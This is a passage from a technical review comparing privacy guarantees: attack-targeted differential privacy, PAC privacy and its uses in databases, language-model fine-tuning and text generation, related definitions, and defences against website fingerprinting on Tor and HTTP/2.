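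They also analysed the 2020 US census, whose state-level figures have ε = 10.6 at δ = one in ten billion. Under the standard conversion, releasing these figures could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points. The analysis based on Rényi differential privacy lowers that limit to 73 points, and the new analysis lowers it to 52. That is still a large increase, since an attacker who would be right 24% of the time without the release could be right 76% of the time with it. State-level figures are also only one of eight levels of detail in the census. For the whole census algorithm, Gomez and colleagues give μ = 2.702, which allows a gain of up to 82 points.

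### Why contents can be safe when membership is not

With ε = 8, an attacker's odds of guessing correctly can rise at most 2,981-fold. That is enough to go from even odds to near certainty on a yes-or-no question such as membership. A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so the probability of guessing it rises to at most about three in a million.

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, turn this into a general limit for attackers who know less than the standard one. If p is the chance that a guess would be right without the release, then with δ = 0 the release can raise it to at most

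e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

The limit also covers attacks on many people at once if their secrets are independent. Suppose that without the release, an attacker would guess each of 1,000 secrets correctly 1% of the time, for an average of 10 correct guesses. With the release at ε = 1, the average is at most about 27.

The acceptable privacy budget, ε, for a secret therefore depends on how easily someone could guess it. Swanberg and colleagues set δ = 0.00001 and calculated, for the most guessable secret of each type, the largest ε that keeps the attacker's gain within 5% of the greatest possible gain.

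| Secret | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 17.8 |
| Person's name in a company email | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password chosen by its owner | 0.25 |

They used GPT-2 to estimate how easily a name can be guessed from the surrounding text. For passwords, they assumed that a few, such as 123456789, are extremely popular. The same privacy budget can therefore protect people very unequally. At ε = 1, the attacker's gain could reach 24% for the most common password but stays far below 5% for a typical one.

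Swanberg and colleagues compared their limit with the best possible attack on a Gaussian mechanism. The attack matched the limit almost exactly when all secrets were equally likely, but fell short of it for names and passwords, so the budgets in the table may be stricter than necessary. An attack on a fine-tuned GPT-2 did much worse still at ε = 10, as attacks did in earlier audits where the attacker saw only the finished model.

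*From Mean to Extreme* (2024) assumes an even weaker attacker, who has neither the other records nor a list of candidates, and gives limits on what that attacker can reconstruct.

### Success that owes nothing to the release

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) introduced reconstruction robustness, which limits the probability that an attacker recovers a record to within a chosen error. *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy with Applications to Noise Calibration* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this measure can indicate a serious risk even when nothing has leaked.

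They trained a classifier on separate data to guess a person's race or ethnicity from other facts about them. The classifier used no output from the system under test. Reconstruction robustness still gave risk scores of 0.81 for census records and 0.73 for Texas hospital records, because it counts every correct guess. As with the insurer and the smoking study, these guesses rely on patterns in the population and would succeed whether or not the person took part.

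Guerra-Balboa and colleagues propose reconstruction advantage instead. It is the attacker's success rate when the target's record is in the data, minus the success rate against the same target when another random person's record replaces it. The classifier scores 0 on this measure for both datasets.

Their second objection is that earlier limits on reconstruction robustness assumed attackers knew nothing about the target beforehand. In tests on handwritten digits, attackers exceeded those limits when they knew which digit the target image showed. Kulynych and colleagues' formula still holds in such cases if the baseline includes everything the attacker knows about the target, but a data holder who overlooks some of that knowledge will underestimate the risk.

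Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove limits for both kinds of attacker. In their example, DP-SGD takes 100 steps, each using the whole dataset, and the secret record is one of ten equally likely candidates. Keeping reconstruction advantage within 10% requires a noise multiplier of 22 if the attacker knows nothing specific about the target, and about 36 under their general limit, which covers an attacker who might know anything at all.

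They also found that methods with the same ε can differ greatly in how well they protect against reconstruction. Optimised unary encoding, which randomises answers on people's own devices, reports the true category only half the time, however large ε is. In their analysis, this keeps reconstruction advantage below 50%, whereas ordinary randomised answers become almost fully exposed as ε grows.

### If a different attack arrives

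Suppose the data holder in the DP-SGD example chose a noise multiplier of 22, but the attacker knew part of the target's record. Under the general limit, the attacker's reconstruction advantage could then be as high as about 16%, instead of the intended 10%. For membership inference, the advantage is at most 18%. The model still has an ε of about 1.8 at δ = 0.00001, and that guarantee holds against any attacker. The data holder can therefore calculate how much the protection weakens, which a developer who relies on dropout cannot do.

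The fallback guarantee is much weaker when the original target allowed a large ε. An ε of 17.8 protects a random nine-digit number, but it guarantees almost no protection if the records also contain common passwords or if being in the dataset reveals a diagnosis. If the number appears in ten records, the ε per record has to be about 1.8 to give the same protection.

Later releases also reduce the margin. When a data holder publishes several results about the same people, the combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ values. If each release has μ = 1, the advantage is at most 38% after one release, 52% after two, and 68% after four. To stay within a target, the data holder has to plan for future releases before choosing the noise for the first.

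### Who chooses the tolerated risk?

An attack target is easier to discuss than ε, but someone still has to pick it. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026), Pathiraja and Reiter have the practitioner decide what odds of learning a sensitive fact are acceptable, then convert those odds into ε. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) classifies possible attacks so that data holders can work out which ones matter, and applies the scheme to birth records released by Israel's Ministry of Health. Kulynych and colleagues leave open which error rates would satisfy data protection law, but note that the 5% false positive rate common in science may not be suitable.

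A data holder can make a release look much safer through the choice of baseline. Suppose 1% of a population has HIV. For a marketer who knows only that figure, a release with μ = 1 raises the chance of correctly identifying a given person as HIV-positive from 1% to at most 9.2%. A journalist who has read about the person may already put the chance at 25%, and the same release could raise it to 63%. Both calculations are correct, but a data holder who publishes only the first hides the risk to people who are already well known to others. Kulynych and colleagues call this baseline gaming and want data holders to justify their baselines openly.

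Swanberg and colleagues likewise warn against using their limits as a general excuse for weaker protection. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) proves stronger limits for a slightly less informed attacker and recommends that data holders publish such limits alongside the worst-case guarantee. If they also publish μ or the whole trade-off curve, outsiders can work out the risk from attackers the data holders did not consider.

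## What is gained and lost when the guarantee assumes something about the data?

A data holder who sets the noise to defend against a chosen attack is still using differential privacy, which must hold for every possible dataset. A guarantee that assumes the data comes from a known source doesn't have to cover datasets that the source would almost never produce, so it may need much less noise. But it can fail to protect people whose data doesn't fit the assumption.

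The most developed guarantee of this kind is PAC privacy, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from machine learning theory. Xiao and Devadas (2023) define it as a game in *PAC Privacy*. A data holder draws a dataset at random from a distribution that the attacker knows, runs an algorithm on it and publishes the result. The attacker then tries to recover something about the dataset, such as one person's record. The algorithm satisfies PAC privacy if no attacker, even with unlimited computing power, can succeed more often than a stated limit.

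### Setting the noise by simulation

The data holder finds the right amount of noise by experiment:

1. Draw many datasets from the known distribution.
2. Run the algorithm on each one without noise and record the outputs.
3. Measure how much the outputs vary, and in which directions.
4. Run the algorithm on the real dataset and add Gaussian noise in proportion to that variation.

Nobody has to work out the algorithm's sensitivity, which is a great advantage for neural networks, where it is usually unknown.

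The amount of noise also depends on a budget for mutual information, which is the average amount by which the output reduces an attacker's uncertainty about the data:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty about the dataset X before seeing the output Y, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are measured in nats. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

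If the output is a single number with variance s², Gaussian noise with variance s²/(2B) keeps the mutual information within a budget of B. With a budget of 0.125 nats, the noise variance is 4s², so the noise has twice the standard deviation of the output.

The budget limits every attack at once, because nothing an attacker computes from the output can contain more information about the data than the output does. Suppose the attacker's best guess without the release succeeds with probability p₀. With the release, the probability of success p must satisfy

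p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ B

With B = 0.125, the accuracy of a guess that was right 50% of the time can rise to at most 74.5%. The table gives the limits for other budgets. Its last column shows the ε at which differential privacy, with δ = 0, would set the same limit on a guess whose accuracy starts at 50%.

| Budget (nats) | Limit for a 50% guess | Limit for a 1% guess | ε with the same limit for a 50% guess |
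|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 36% | none |
| 0.25 | 83.8% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.125 | 74.5% | 9.2% | 1.1 |
| 1/128 | 56.2% | 2.5% | 0.25 |
| 0.00023 | 51.1% | 1.2% | 0.04 |

### Why stable outputs need little noise

When an algorithm publishes many numbers, PAC privacy adds noise separately in each direction, according to how much the outputs vary in that direction. If the standard deviations along the separate directions are s₁, s₂ and so on, the noise has a typical length of

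(s₁ + s₂ + …) / √(2B)

Suppose an algorithm publishes 10,000 numbers, and its outputs typically lie at a distance of 1 from their average. If all the variation is along one line, a budget of 0.125 nats requires noise with a length of 2. If the variation is spread evenly over all 10,000 directions, the same budget requires noise with a length of 200. PAC privacy therefore avoids differential privacy's growth in noise with dimension only when the outputs are stable in most directions.

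Xiao and Devadas tested this on the average of about 30,000 images chosen at random from the 60,000 in CIFAR-10. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. With a budget of 1 nat, PAC privacy needed noise of length 0.28, while a worst-case guarantee needed 17.7, or 63 times as much.

That comparison uses an unusually strict form of differential privacy. To keep the total for all 60,000 images within 1 nat in the worst case, Xiao and Devadas allowed each image only 1/60,000 of a nat, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.03 at δ = 0.00001. Under PAC privacy, the average image's share is just as small, but a single image could account for much of the 1 nat, which is enough to let a 50% guess about that image rise to any accuracy. If the data holder only wanted to keep every such guess below 70%, differentially private noise with a standard deviation equal to the sensitivity would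 be enough. Its length here would be about 0.10, shorter than the PAC noise.

PAC privacy has a clearer advantage when the sensitivity is unknown. In another test, Xiao and Devadas trained a small neural network with 24,790 parameters on half of the MNIST digits and added noise once, after training. Accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.5%. They could not compute a worst-case noise level for comparison. But the budget was again 1 nat, so the proven protection against membership inference is weak.

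Simulation can require a lot of computation, because each draw runs the whole algorithm again, and the number of draws needed to measure every direction grows with the number of coordinates. Xiao and Devadas also give a method that needs less computation. It measures only the distances between outputs and adds equal noise in every direction, but for the CIFAR-10 average it required 14 times as much noise.

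### What the average can hide

Mutual information is an average, so a release can stay within its budget while exposing a few unusual people. Suppose a clinic publishes a score based on one randomly chosen patient's record. The score is 0 for 99% of patients and 100 for the 1% who have a rare disease. Its variance is 99, so a budget of 0.125 nats requires noise with a standard deviation of about 20. If the patient has the disease, the published number will be around 100, which is five standard deviations from 0 and almost certainly reveals the diagnosis. Differential privacy at ε = 1 would add Laplace noise of scale 100, because it has to protect every patient, including those with rare records.

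More exact calculations could remove even the noise that PAC privacy adds. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, prove that the standard formula is exact only when the noisy output follows a bell curve. Otherwise, it adds more noise than the budget requires. The clinic could publish the exact score and leak only 0.056 nats on average, well within its budget, but this would expose every chosen patient with the disease.

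Zhang and Vorobeychik propose Residual-PAC privacy, which sets a target for how much uncertainty must remain after the release. Their software searches for the least noise that meets the target against an attacker who makes the best possible inference. In their experiments, this balanced privacy and accuracy better than standard PAC noise or differential privacy. The method uses the privacy budget more efficiently, but a data holder worried about rare records would need a separate limit for them.

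### Who vouches for the distribution?

A hospital can't draw a new set of patients from the process that produced its real ones, and it rarely knows that process well enough to simulate it. Xiao and Devadas acknowledge that PAC privacy doesn't apply when the data holder can't simulate the data. For a fixed dataset, they suggest that the data holder create the randomness by choosing a random half of the records and keeping the choice secret. Each person then has a 50% chance of being chosen, and nobody has to assume a model of the population.

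The systems researchers presented in 2026 follow this approach. Most prepare 128 candidate halves in advance, with each person in exactly 64 of them, and pick one at random as the secret. The software can then run the algorithm on every candidate and calculate the noise exactly instead of estimating it.

Using random halves solves the problem of the unknown distribution, but PAC privacy then protects a narrower secret, which is the half of the dataset the data holder chose. The guarantee assumes that the attacker already knows everyone in the full dataset. If that dataset is an HIV clinic's patient list, being on the list at all is the sensitive fact, and differential privacy protects it while this form of PAC privacy does not.

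Proponents correctly reply that an attacker who doesn't know the full dataset has even less chance of identifying the chosen half. But such an attacker may still learn who is in the full dataset. Proponents also point out that researchers already test membership inference by training on a random part of a known collection. The guarantee fits those tests well, but it doesn't necessarily address the harm that a patient fears.

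### Answering many questions

Repeated releases use up the mutual-information budget, just as they use up ε. A data holder who knows all the releases in advance can save some of the budget by calculating their noise jointly. Xiao and Devadas planned two sets of averages from 100 hospital records, one for age and weight and one for blood pressure. For the same total budget, the noise had a combined length of 7.32 when calculated separately for each set and 4.57 when calculated jointly.

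An attacker who chooses each question after seeing the previous answers is harder to defend against. Suppose the answer to a question is 1 for one candidate half and 0 for the other 127. The variance is about 0.008, so the answer seems to need little noise. But if earlier answers have already narrowed the possibilities to that half and one other, the variance for the attacker is 0.25, about 32 times as large, and the noise is too small.

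Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, solve this by tracking what the attacker could have learned. After each answer, the software updates the probability of every candidate and uses these probabilities to set the noise for the next answer. The total leakage is then at most the sum of the budgets for the individual answers.

The data holder must use the same half for every question. If a new half were drawn each time, almost everyone would have been in at least one of them after 20 questions. An attacker could then guess that any given person had taken part and nearly always be right, so a limit on how much the answers improved that guess would mean little.

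Zhu and colleagues used the method to protect a model's predictions instead of its parameters. The model stays on a server, and users see only noisy answers to their questions. Retraining on a different half can change the parameters a lot while barely changing the predictions, so the predictions need less noise. On CIFAR-10, they reached 87.79% accuracy with a budget of 2⁻³² nats per question. After a million questions, an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether an example was in the training data could rise from 50% to at most 51.08%.

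This limit on membership inference is about the same as the one set by differential privacy at ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.00001. The comparison converts one limit into the other and doesn't test a model trained with ε = 0.04. Such a model would also protect people's presence in the full dataset.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used the private model to label 210,000 public images, then trained a new model on those labels. The new model reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it can answer unlimited questions because the private data has no further influence on it. The limit on an attacker's success at guessing whether a record was in the private data was 50.49%. This method requires suitable public data.

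### Databases

PAC-DB, an earlier system, ran each database query 128 times, each time on a different random half of the data. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gets the same kind of answer from a single run. The software converts each customer's identifier into a scrambled string of 64 bits, one for each of 64 random halves, and each bit records whether the customer belongs to that half. As the query runs, the software keeps a total for each half. At the end, it picks one of the totals, scales it up to the full dataset and adds noise based on how much the totals vary. Queries take about twice as long as they do without privacy protection, but run at least ten times faster than in PAC-DB.

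Battiston and colleagues report that an earlier evaluation found PAC-DB much more accurate than differential privacy for the same level of protection. The comparison depends on the query, and differential privacy can need far less noise for a simple count. In a count of 10,000 customers, the totals for different halves have a standard deviation of about 50. With a budget of 1/128 nat, PAC-DB's formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 400. Laplace noise that limits a membership guess to the same 56% chance of success has a standard deviation of about 6, because one customer changes the count by at most 1.

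In return, the extra PAC noise limits what an attacker can learn about any group of customers, not just one. PAC-DB also has an advantage with more complex queries, because it automatically measures how much the results vary. To use differential privacy when customers can place any number of orders, an expert first has to find or impose a limit on one customer's effect.

The new system can reshuffle customers into new halves for every query, giving each query its own budget. But an analyst who asks the same question 10,000 times could average the answers and reduce the error a hundredfold. The budget for one query doesn't limit what all 10,000 reveal together, so the data holder has to restrict repeated queries.

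### Fine-tuning with "zero" leakage

*PACZERO* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies PAC privacy to fine-tuning language models. At each step, the software picks a random direction in which to change the model's parameters. It tests a small move forwards and a small move backwards on every training example, then works out which move would help each of the 128 candidate halves more. This gives one bit per half, forwards or backwards.

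If all the halves agree, the software makes that move without adding noise, since the bit can't reveal which half is the secret one. If they disagree, it sometimes flips the secret half's bit or adds Gaussian noise to it. In the strictest version, it ignores the secret half and follows the majority. The mutual information between the finished model and the choice of half is then zero, and an attacker guessing whether someone was in the chosen half will be right 50% of the time.

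The table compares the majority version with two differentially private methods that also test random moves. The SST-2 task is to classify a sentence as positive or negative, and the SQuAD task is to answer questions about a passage. Both scores are out of 100.

| Method | SST-2, OPT-6.7B | SST-2, Llama 3.1 8B | SQuAD, OPT-6.7B | SQuAD, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPZero, ε = 2 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 78.5 | 88.4 |
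| DP-AggZO, ε = 2 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| PACZero, majority version | 91.6 | 92.8 | 77.1 | 87.8 |
| One random direction per step, no privacy | 93.6 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 89.0 |

Differential privacy scores slightly higher in most of these cases and almost 6 points higher in one. PACZero does better when the privacy target is stricter. On SST-2 with a smaller model, it scored 90.1, while the best differentially private run with ε of 1 or less scored 86.9. All of these models trained on at most 1,000 examples, which is difficult for differential privacy because its noise matters more when the dataset is small.

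The two guarantees also protect different things. PACZero's majority version bases every step on all 1,000 examples and never uses the secret half, so the model reveals nothing about that half. But it adds no noise to hide whether a person was among the 1,000, or what that person's record contained. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge this, calling differential privacy the stronger guarantee and leaving open how much an attacker could learn about the full dataset. They reply that PAC privacy assumes an attacker who already knows that dataset, and that each step releases only one bit. The 50% figure therefore gives no assurance to an organisation whose members' participation is secret.

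### Generating private text

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) extends private prediction to text generation. It uses 128 versions of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on a different candidate half of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles. For each token, every version votes for one of 200 tokens to which the original public model assigns high probability. In one test, all 128 versions agreed at 83% of positions, where the method needs no noise. At the other positions, it adds noise to the vote of the version whose training half is secret. With a budget of 2⁻³² nats per token, this kept 74% of the accuracy gain from ordinary fine-tuning, or 84% when the models chose tokens with some randomness.

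Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani then compared their method with PMixED, a differentially private method that blends predictions from several privately fine-tuned models with those of a public one. For both methods, they limited the chance of a correct membership guess to 73%, which corresponds to ε = 1. The table shows how often each method predicted the next token correctly. The PMixED results use the more generous of two ways to calculate the privacy budget.

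| Method | Total budget spread over 100 tokens | Total budget spread over a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| PMixED | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| PAC-private generation | 30.9% | 30.9% |

PMixED kept at most 56% of the accuracy its models gained from the private articles, compared with 98% for the PAC method. PMixED had to spread its privacy budget over a million tokens, which left so little for each one that it answered 85% of questions from the public model alone.

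The comparison puts PMixED at some disadvantage. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani used their own version of the software and at most 32 models, while PMixED's designers used 80 and a much larger collection of text. PMixED also protects an article's presence in the whole collection. The gap is still large, mainly because PMixED has to divide its privacy budget among all the tokens, while the PAC method needs no noise where its models agree. This difference would remain with more data.

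The PAC method does not stop a model from repeating private text. In one test, half of the models were forced to complete a planted phrase. With a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats, an attacker could not tell whether the secret half contained the phrase, but the system still completed it about 50% of the time either way. If the phrase were someone's phone number, the attacker could use it without knowing which half it came from. Running all 128 models also made the system five times slower than a single model.

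### Naming the secrets and the attacker's beliefs

Researchers were relaxing differential privacy's worst case long before PAC privacy. Pufferfish privacy asks the data holder to list pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as "Alice has flu" and "Alice does not have flu", along with the distributions that the data might come from. For every listed pair s and s′, every listed distribution θ and every output o, the algorithm must satisfy

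Pr[M = o | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M = o | s′, θ]

These probabilities include the randomness of the data as well as the noise. As a result, Pufferfish can require less noise than differential privacy or more. If Alice lives in a household of five who always catch flu together, her illness changes the number of cases by five, and the noise has to hide that whole change. Differential privacy at the same ε would only hide a change of one. If the listed distributions leave out such households, Alice gets less protection than she was promised.

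Lu and Sridharan (2026) note in *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* that Pufferfish algorithms are slow unless the data holder makes assumptions about the data's distribution. Blowfish, a related definition, instead describes the attacker's knowledge as fixed facts about the dataset.

Lu and Sridharan argue that an attacker is extremely unlikely to know every record but one, and more likely to have stolen the contents of one badly protected server. Their measure, predictability, is how much a release improves such an attacker's predictions about the average person in the rest of the data. Suppose the stolen records include few smokers, and the data holder then publishes the overall share of smokers. The attacker can work out that many of the remaining people smoke. Differential privacy allows this inference, as it allows an insurer to learn from a smoking study, but under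 predictability it counts as a leak.

Lu and Sridharan prove that neither predictability nor differential privacy implies the other. For example, publishing one person's full record violates differential privacy but scores well on predictability, because it barely improves predictions about the average of a million other people. They also derive a way to fit the noise to the attacker and the sensitive question, and prove better accuracy bounds for linear regression than with equal noise in every direction. This does not show that their method is more accurate than the best differentially private one. They recommend using predictability alongside differential privacy.

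### When the attacker's ignorance provides the noise

Election officials publish exact vote counts, and few people worry that this reveals how anyone voted. Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, examines whether a version of differential privacy can justify that intuition by assuming that the attacker knows only part of the data.

Suppose 10,000 people vote, each equally likely to choose "yes" or "no". To an attacker who knows none of the votes, the count of "yes" votes has a standard deviation of 50, which hides one person's vote about as well as added noise of that size would. If the attacker knows all but 100 of the votes, the standard deviation falls to 5. If everyone votes "yes", the exact count reveals every vote.

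Desfontaines found that earlier definitions of this kind break down when people's data are correlated, and proposed an additional condition to fix them. The thesis also separates attackers who only know some records from those who can add their own. Publishing a count only if it reaches 20 can work against attackers who only know records. But an attacker who can add records could add 19 matching ones and, if the count is published, learn that at least one other person matches.

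An attacker's uncertainty about the data also offers less protection when the data holder publishes more than once. If the holder published exact vote counts with and without Alice, subtracting one from the other would reveal her vote, as with Mr X's medical record. The other votes cancel out, so the attacker doesn't need to know them, whereas fresh random noise in each count would not cancel out.

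Some tasks cannot be done privately even against an attacker who knows very little. Desfontaines proves this for cardinality estimators, compact summaries used to count the distinct people in large datasets, which can be merged without counting anyone twice.

### Limits that depend on distance or on the person

Two other approaches adjust the guarantee without assuming anything about how the data arose. Distance-based privacy gives strong protection to similar secrets and weaker protection to very different ones. If two secrets are a distance d apart, the output probabilities may differ by a factor of up to e^(ε·d). NetShaper's guarantee is similar, in that streams that differ by twice the limit get twice the ε.

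If a phone reports its location with ε = 1 per kilometre, the ε between two cafés 100 metres apart is 0.1, so an observer can hardly tell which one the phone is in. The standard noise for this guarantee moves the reported position by 2 kilometres on average. Hiding which part of a country the phone is in would require noise on the scale of the country. The weaker guarantee is enough for someone who wants to hide which café they visited, but not for someone hiding from a violent former partner in another city. The data holder also has to choose a distance measure that matches what people consider sensitive, which is harder for text or medical records than for locations.

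Per-person accounting keeps the algorithm the same but calculates a separate privacy loss for each record. DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide a gradient at the clipping limit, yet many gradients are much shorter. If a person's gradient is a tenth as long as the limit, it shifts the noisy update a tenth as much, so that person's privacy loss for the step is lower. A data holder can use this to show that many people have more protection than the stated ε guarantees, or to keep using each person's data until that person's budget runs out.

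People with unusual records usually benefit least. Their gradients tend to be longer, so their personal ε may be close to the worst-case value even when the average is much lower. The data holder can't simply publish everyone's personal ε, because each value depends on a private record and could reveal that the record is unusual.

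## Which other defences hide traffic, and how well do they hold?

Most defences against traffic analysis don't use differential privacy. Many add dummy packets or split a connection across several routes, and have no guarantee against attacks nobody has tried yet. A few come with a proof. Tamaraw limits how often any attacker can name the right website from a known list, and Pacer makes the traffic pattern depend only on information the operator treats as public. Attackers have overcome most of the low-overhead defences without proofs. Tamaraw has withstood attacks, but it can more than double the data a page uses.

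Researchers usually test these defences on Tor. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Tor sends everything in 512-byte cells. The size of a cell therefore reveals nothing, so an observer has to rely on the number, direction and timing of the cells.

### Padding and splitting without a proof

WTF-PAD sends dummy packets in the gaps between bursts of real traffic. FRONT sends a random number of dummy packets, most of them near the start of a page load. Neither delays real data. TrafficSliver adds no data but sends parts of each page through different Tor entry servers, so the operator of one server sees only part of the pattern.

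In *SoK* (2023), Mathews, Holland and colleagues re-tested nine such defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers knew which defence the user had and its default settings, and they trained their classifiers on defended traffic. They also used packet timing, which some of the original tests had left out.

The table shows how often attackers named the right site. The 2023 figures for WTF-PAD, Walkie-Talkie and Tamaraw come from earlier experiments that Mathews and colleagues collected. The last column gives the strongest published attack listed in *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025). The datasets differ, so small gaps between figures mean little.

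| Defence | Extra data | Extra loading time | Attack accuracy, 2023 review | Strongest attack, 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | 64% | 0% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
| FRONT | 48% | 0% | 81.8% | 95.9% |
| Interspace (random padding) | 98% | 0% | 76.1% | not listed |
| TrafficSliver | 0% | 0% | 5.4% | not listed |
| Walkie-Talkie (makes pairs of sites look alike) | 31% | 34% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Tamaraw | 328% | 242% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

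Mathews and colleagues found that many of the defences were much less secure than their designers had reported. Adversarial noise similarly failed to protect video traffic once attackers retrained their models. Walkie-Talkie has a proven limit on attackers, but the proof assumes that the software knows a page's whole traffic pattern before loading it, and an attack that used packet timing identified almost every site.

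These are closed-world tests, in which the user visits only sites on the attacker's list. In a more realistic test, users could also visit other sites, and the attacker had to spot visits to the listed ones. Against FRONT, the attacker found 71% of those visits, and 97% of the visits it flagged were correct. Real browsing is even harder to analyse, because people load several pages at once and the attacker has to work out where each one starts and ends.

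A weak attack can make a defence look much better than it is. In *Local Order Matters*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on an ordinary processor, using only the direction of each cell. It identified the correct site out of 95 in 94.1% of undefended page loads, but in only 54.2% of those defended with FRONT. Larger attacks that also use timing have reached 95.9% against FRONT.

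TrafficSliver's low figure applies only to an attacker who runs one of the entry servers. The user's internet provider normally sees every part of the connection and can put the parts back together, unless the user spreads the traffic over several providers.

Newer attacks may do better even when the observer sees only one part of the traffic. Lantern, which makes software for avoiding censorship, summarises a 2026 paper on one called DEMUX. Against TrafficSliver, DEMUX had a precision of 94% for its top two guesses, compared with about 40% to 43% for two older attacks. DEMUX is designed to target people who have several pages open, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the 5.4%, but it suggests that the earlier result depended partly on the attacks available at the time.

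Most web traffic doesn't pass through Tor, so an observer already knows which website someone is visiting but may want to know which page. In *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting*, Cebere, Kumar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt FRONT, Tamaraw and other defences using features of HTTP/2, a protocol used for about 60% of browser traffic. They recorded 100 pages from each of five websites and tuned five attacks for every combination of website and defence.

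The protection varied widely between websites. HTTPOS, an older defence that splits requests into pieces, lowered the best attacker's score on Amazon pages to 0.70, where 1 is perfect, but at the same setting the score stayed above 0.97 for the BBC, Reddit, Udemy and Wikipedia. Cebere and colleagues estimate that stronger defences on the user's side would leave an attacker with at least 26 plausible pages out of 100 on four of the websites, though they warn that the estimate may miss some of the leakage. Tamaraw can only be approximated in HTTP/2, because the operating system controls exactly when packets leave.

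### How Tamaraw limits every attacker

Tamaraw sends cells at a different constant rate in each direction. In one common setting, it sends a cell to the user every 12 milliseconds and one from the user every 40 milliseconds. After the page loads, Tamaraw keeps sending dummy cells until the number in each direction reaches a multiple of L, such as 100. A page that needs 1,930 incoming cells then looks the same as one that needs 1,990, since both end at 2,000.

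The only thing left for the attacker to use is the final length. The best strategy is to name whichever site most often produces that length, so nobody can beat

the sum, over all lengths, of (share of page loads with that length) × (share of those loads that come from the most common site)

If a fifth of all page loads end at the same length, and the most common site accounts for 30% of these, that length can add at most 6 percentage points to the attacker's average accuracy. This limit holds for any classifier and any amount of computing power. But researchers calculate it from recordings of a fixed list of sites, so it applies only to those sites and recordings.

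Tamaraw uses less data than a defence that sends at a constant rate all day, because it stops soon after the page has loaded, but this reveals roughly how large the page was.

Pacer avoids this kind of leak by fixing the transmission schedule from public information alone. Suppose a video service wants to hide which film someone is watching, but treats the fact that they are watching as public. It then has to use the same schedule for every film, which gives ε = 0 for the choice of film, as constant-rate shaping does. The overhead depends on how much the operator is willing to make public. If the film's length is public, short films don't need padding to match long ones.

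### Making Tamaraw cheaper

Tamaraw wastes data because it sends packets at the same rates for every page. Khajavi and Wang's version, Adaptive Tamaraw, starts with those rates and switches to more suitable ones once it can identify the kind of page with reasonable confidence.

The preparation happens in advance, using recordings of known sites:

1. The software sorts each site's recordings into a few recurring patterns. The same page can produce several, because its adverts and local content change.
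2. It combines patterns from different sites into sets of at least k patterns. It builds each set by repeatedly adding the pattern that leaves an attacker with the lowest average accuracy.
3. It chooses cheaper sending rates for each set.

While a page loads, the defence uses a classifier to predict which set the traffic belongs to, much as a fingerprinting attack would. Each set has one fixed moment when the software may switch to that set's rates, so the timing of the switch reveals nothing more about which page within the set is loading. In tests, the classifier chose the correct set for 81% of page loads and a wrong one for 9%. For the other 10%, it made no choice, and the original rates stayed in place.

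An observer can usually tell which set the software chose. Khajavi and Wang found that about 96% of page loads with the same switching time and new rates belonged to a single set. Their limit already allows for this, because it assumes that the attacker knows the set and has to guess between the sites in it.

The table gives the results for 95 sites, averaged over 33 combinations of sending rates.

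| Version | Extra data | Extra loading time | Limit on attacker's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamaraw, L = 100 | 158% | 83% | not given |
| Adaptive, L = 100, k = 2 | 136% | 68% | about 75% |
| Adaptive, L = 100, k = 7 | 144% | 74% | 45% |
| Tamaraw, L = 1,000 | 258% | 199% | not given |
| Adaptive, L = 1,000, k = 2 | 223% | 135% | not given |
| Adaptive, L = 1,000, k = 30 | 248% | 150% | below 17% |

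Khajavi and Wang report a saving of up to 99 percentage points and a limit below 30%, but no single setting gives both. Larger sets protect users better but save less. The 99 points are the sum of a 35-point fall in extra data and a 64-point fall in extra loading time, at L = 1,000 and k = 2.

They also attacked the defence with four leading classifiers at L = 100 and k = 7. The best classifier identified the right site in 33% to 40% of page loads, depending on the sending rates. The limits for those rates were 35% to 43%, close to what the attack achieved. The strongest attack listed against the original Tamaraw reached only 25.3%, so part of the saving probably comes from weaker protection, although the settings may differ.

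Adaptive Tamaraw's savings nearly disappear on sites outside its training set. If a user accepts loading times at most 10% longer, original Tamaraw needs 279% extra data. Adaptive Tamaraw needs 227% for sites in its training set and 277% for other sites.

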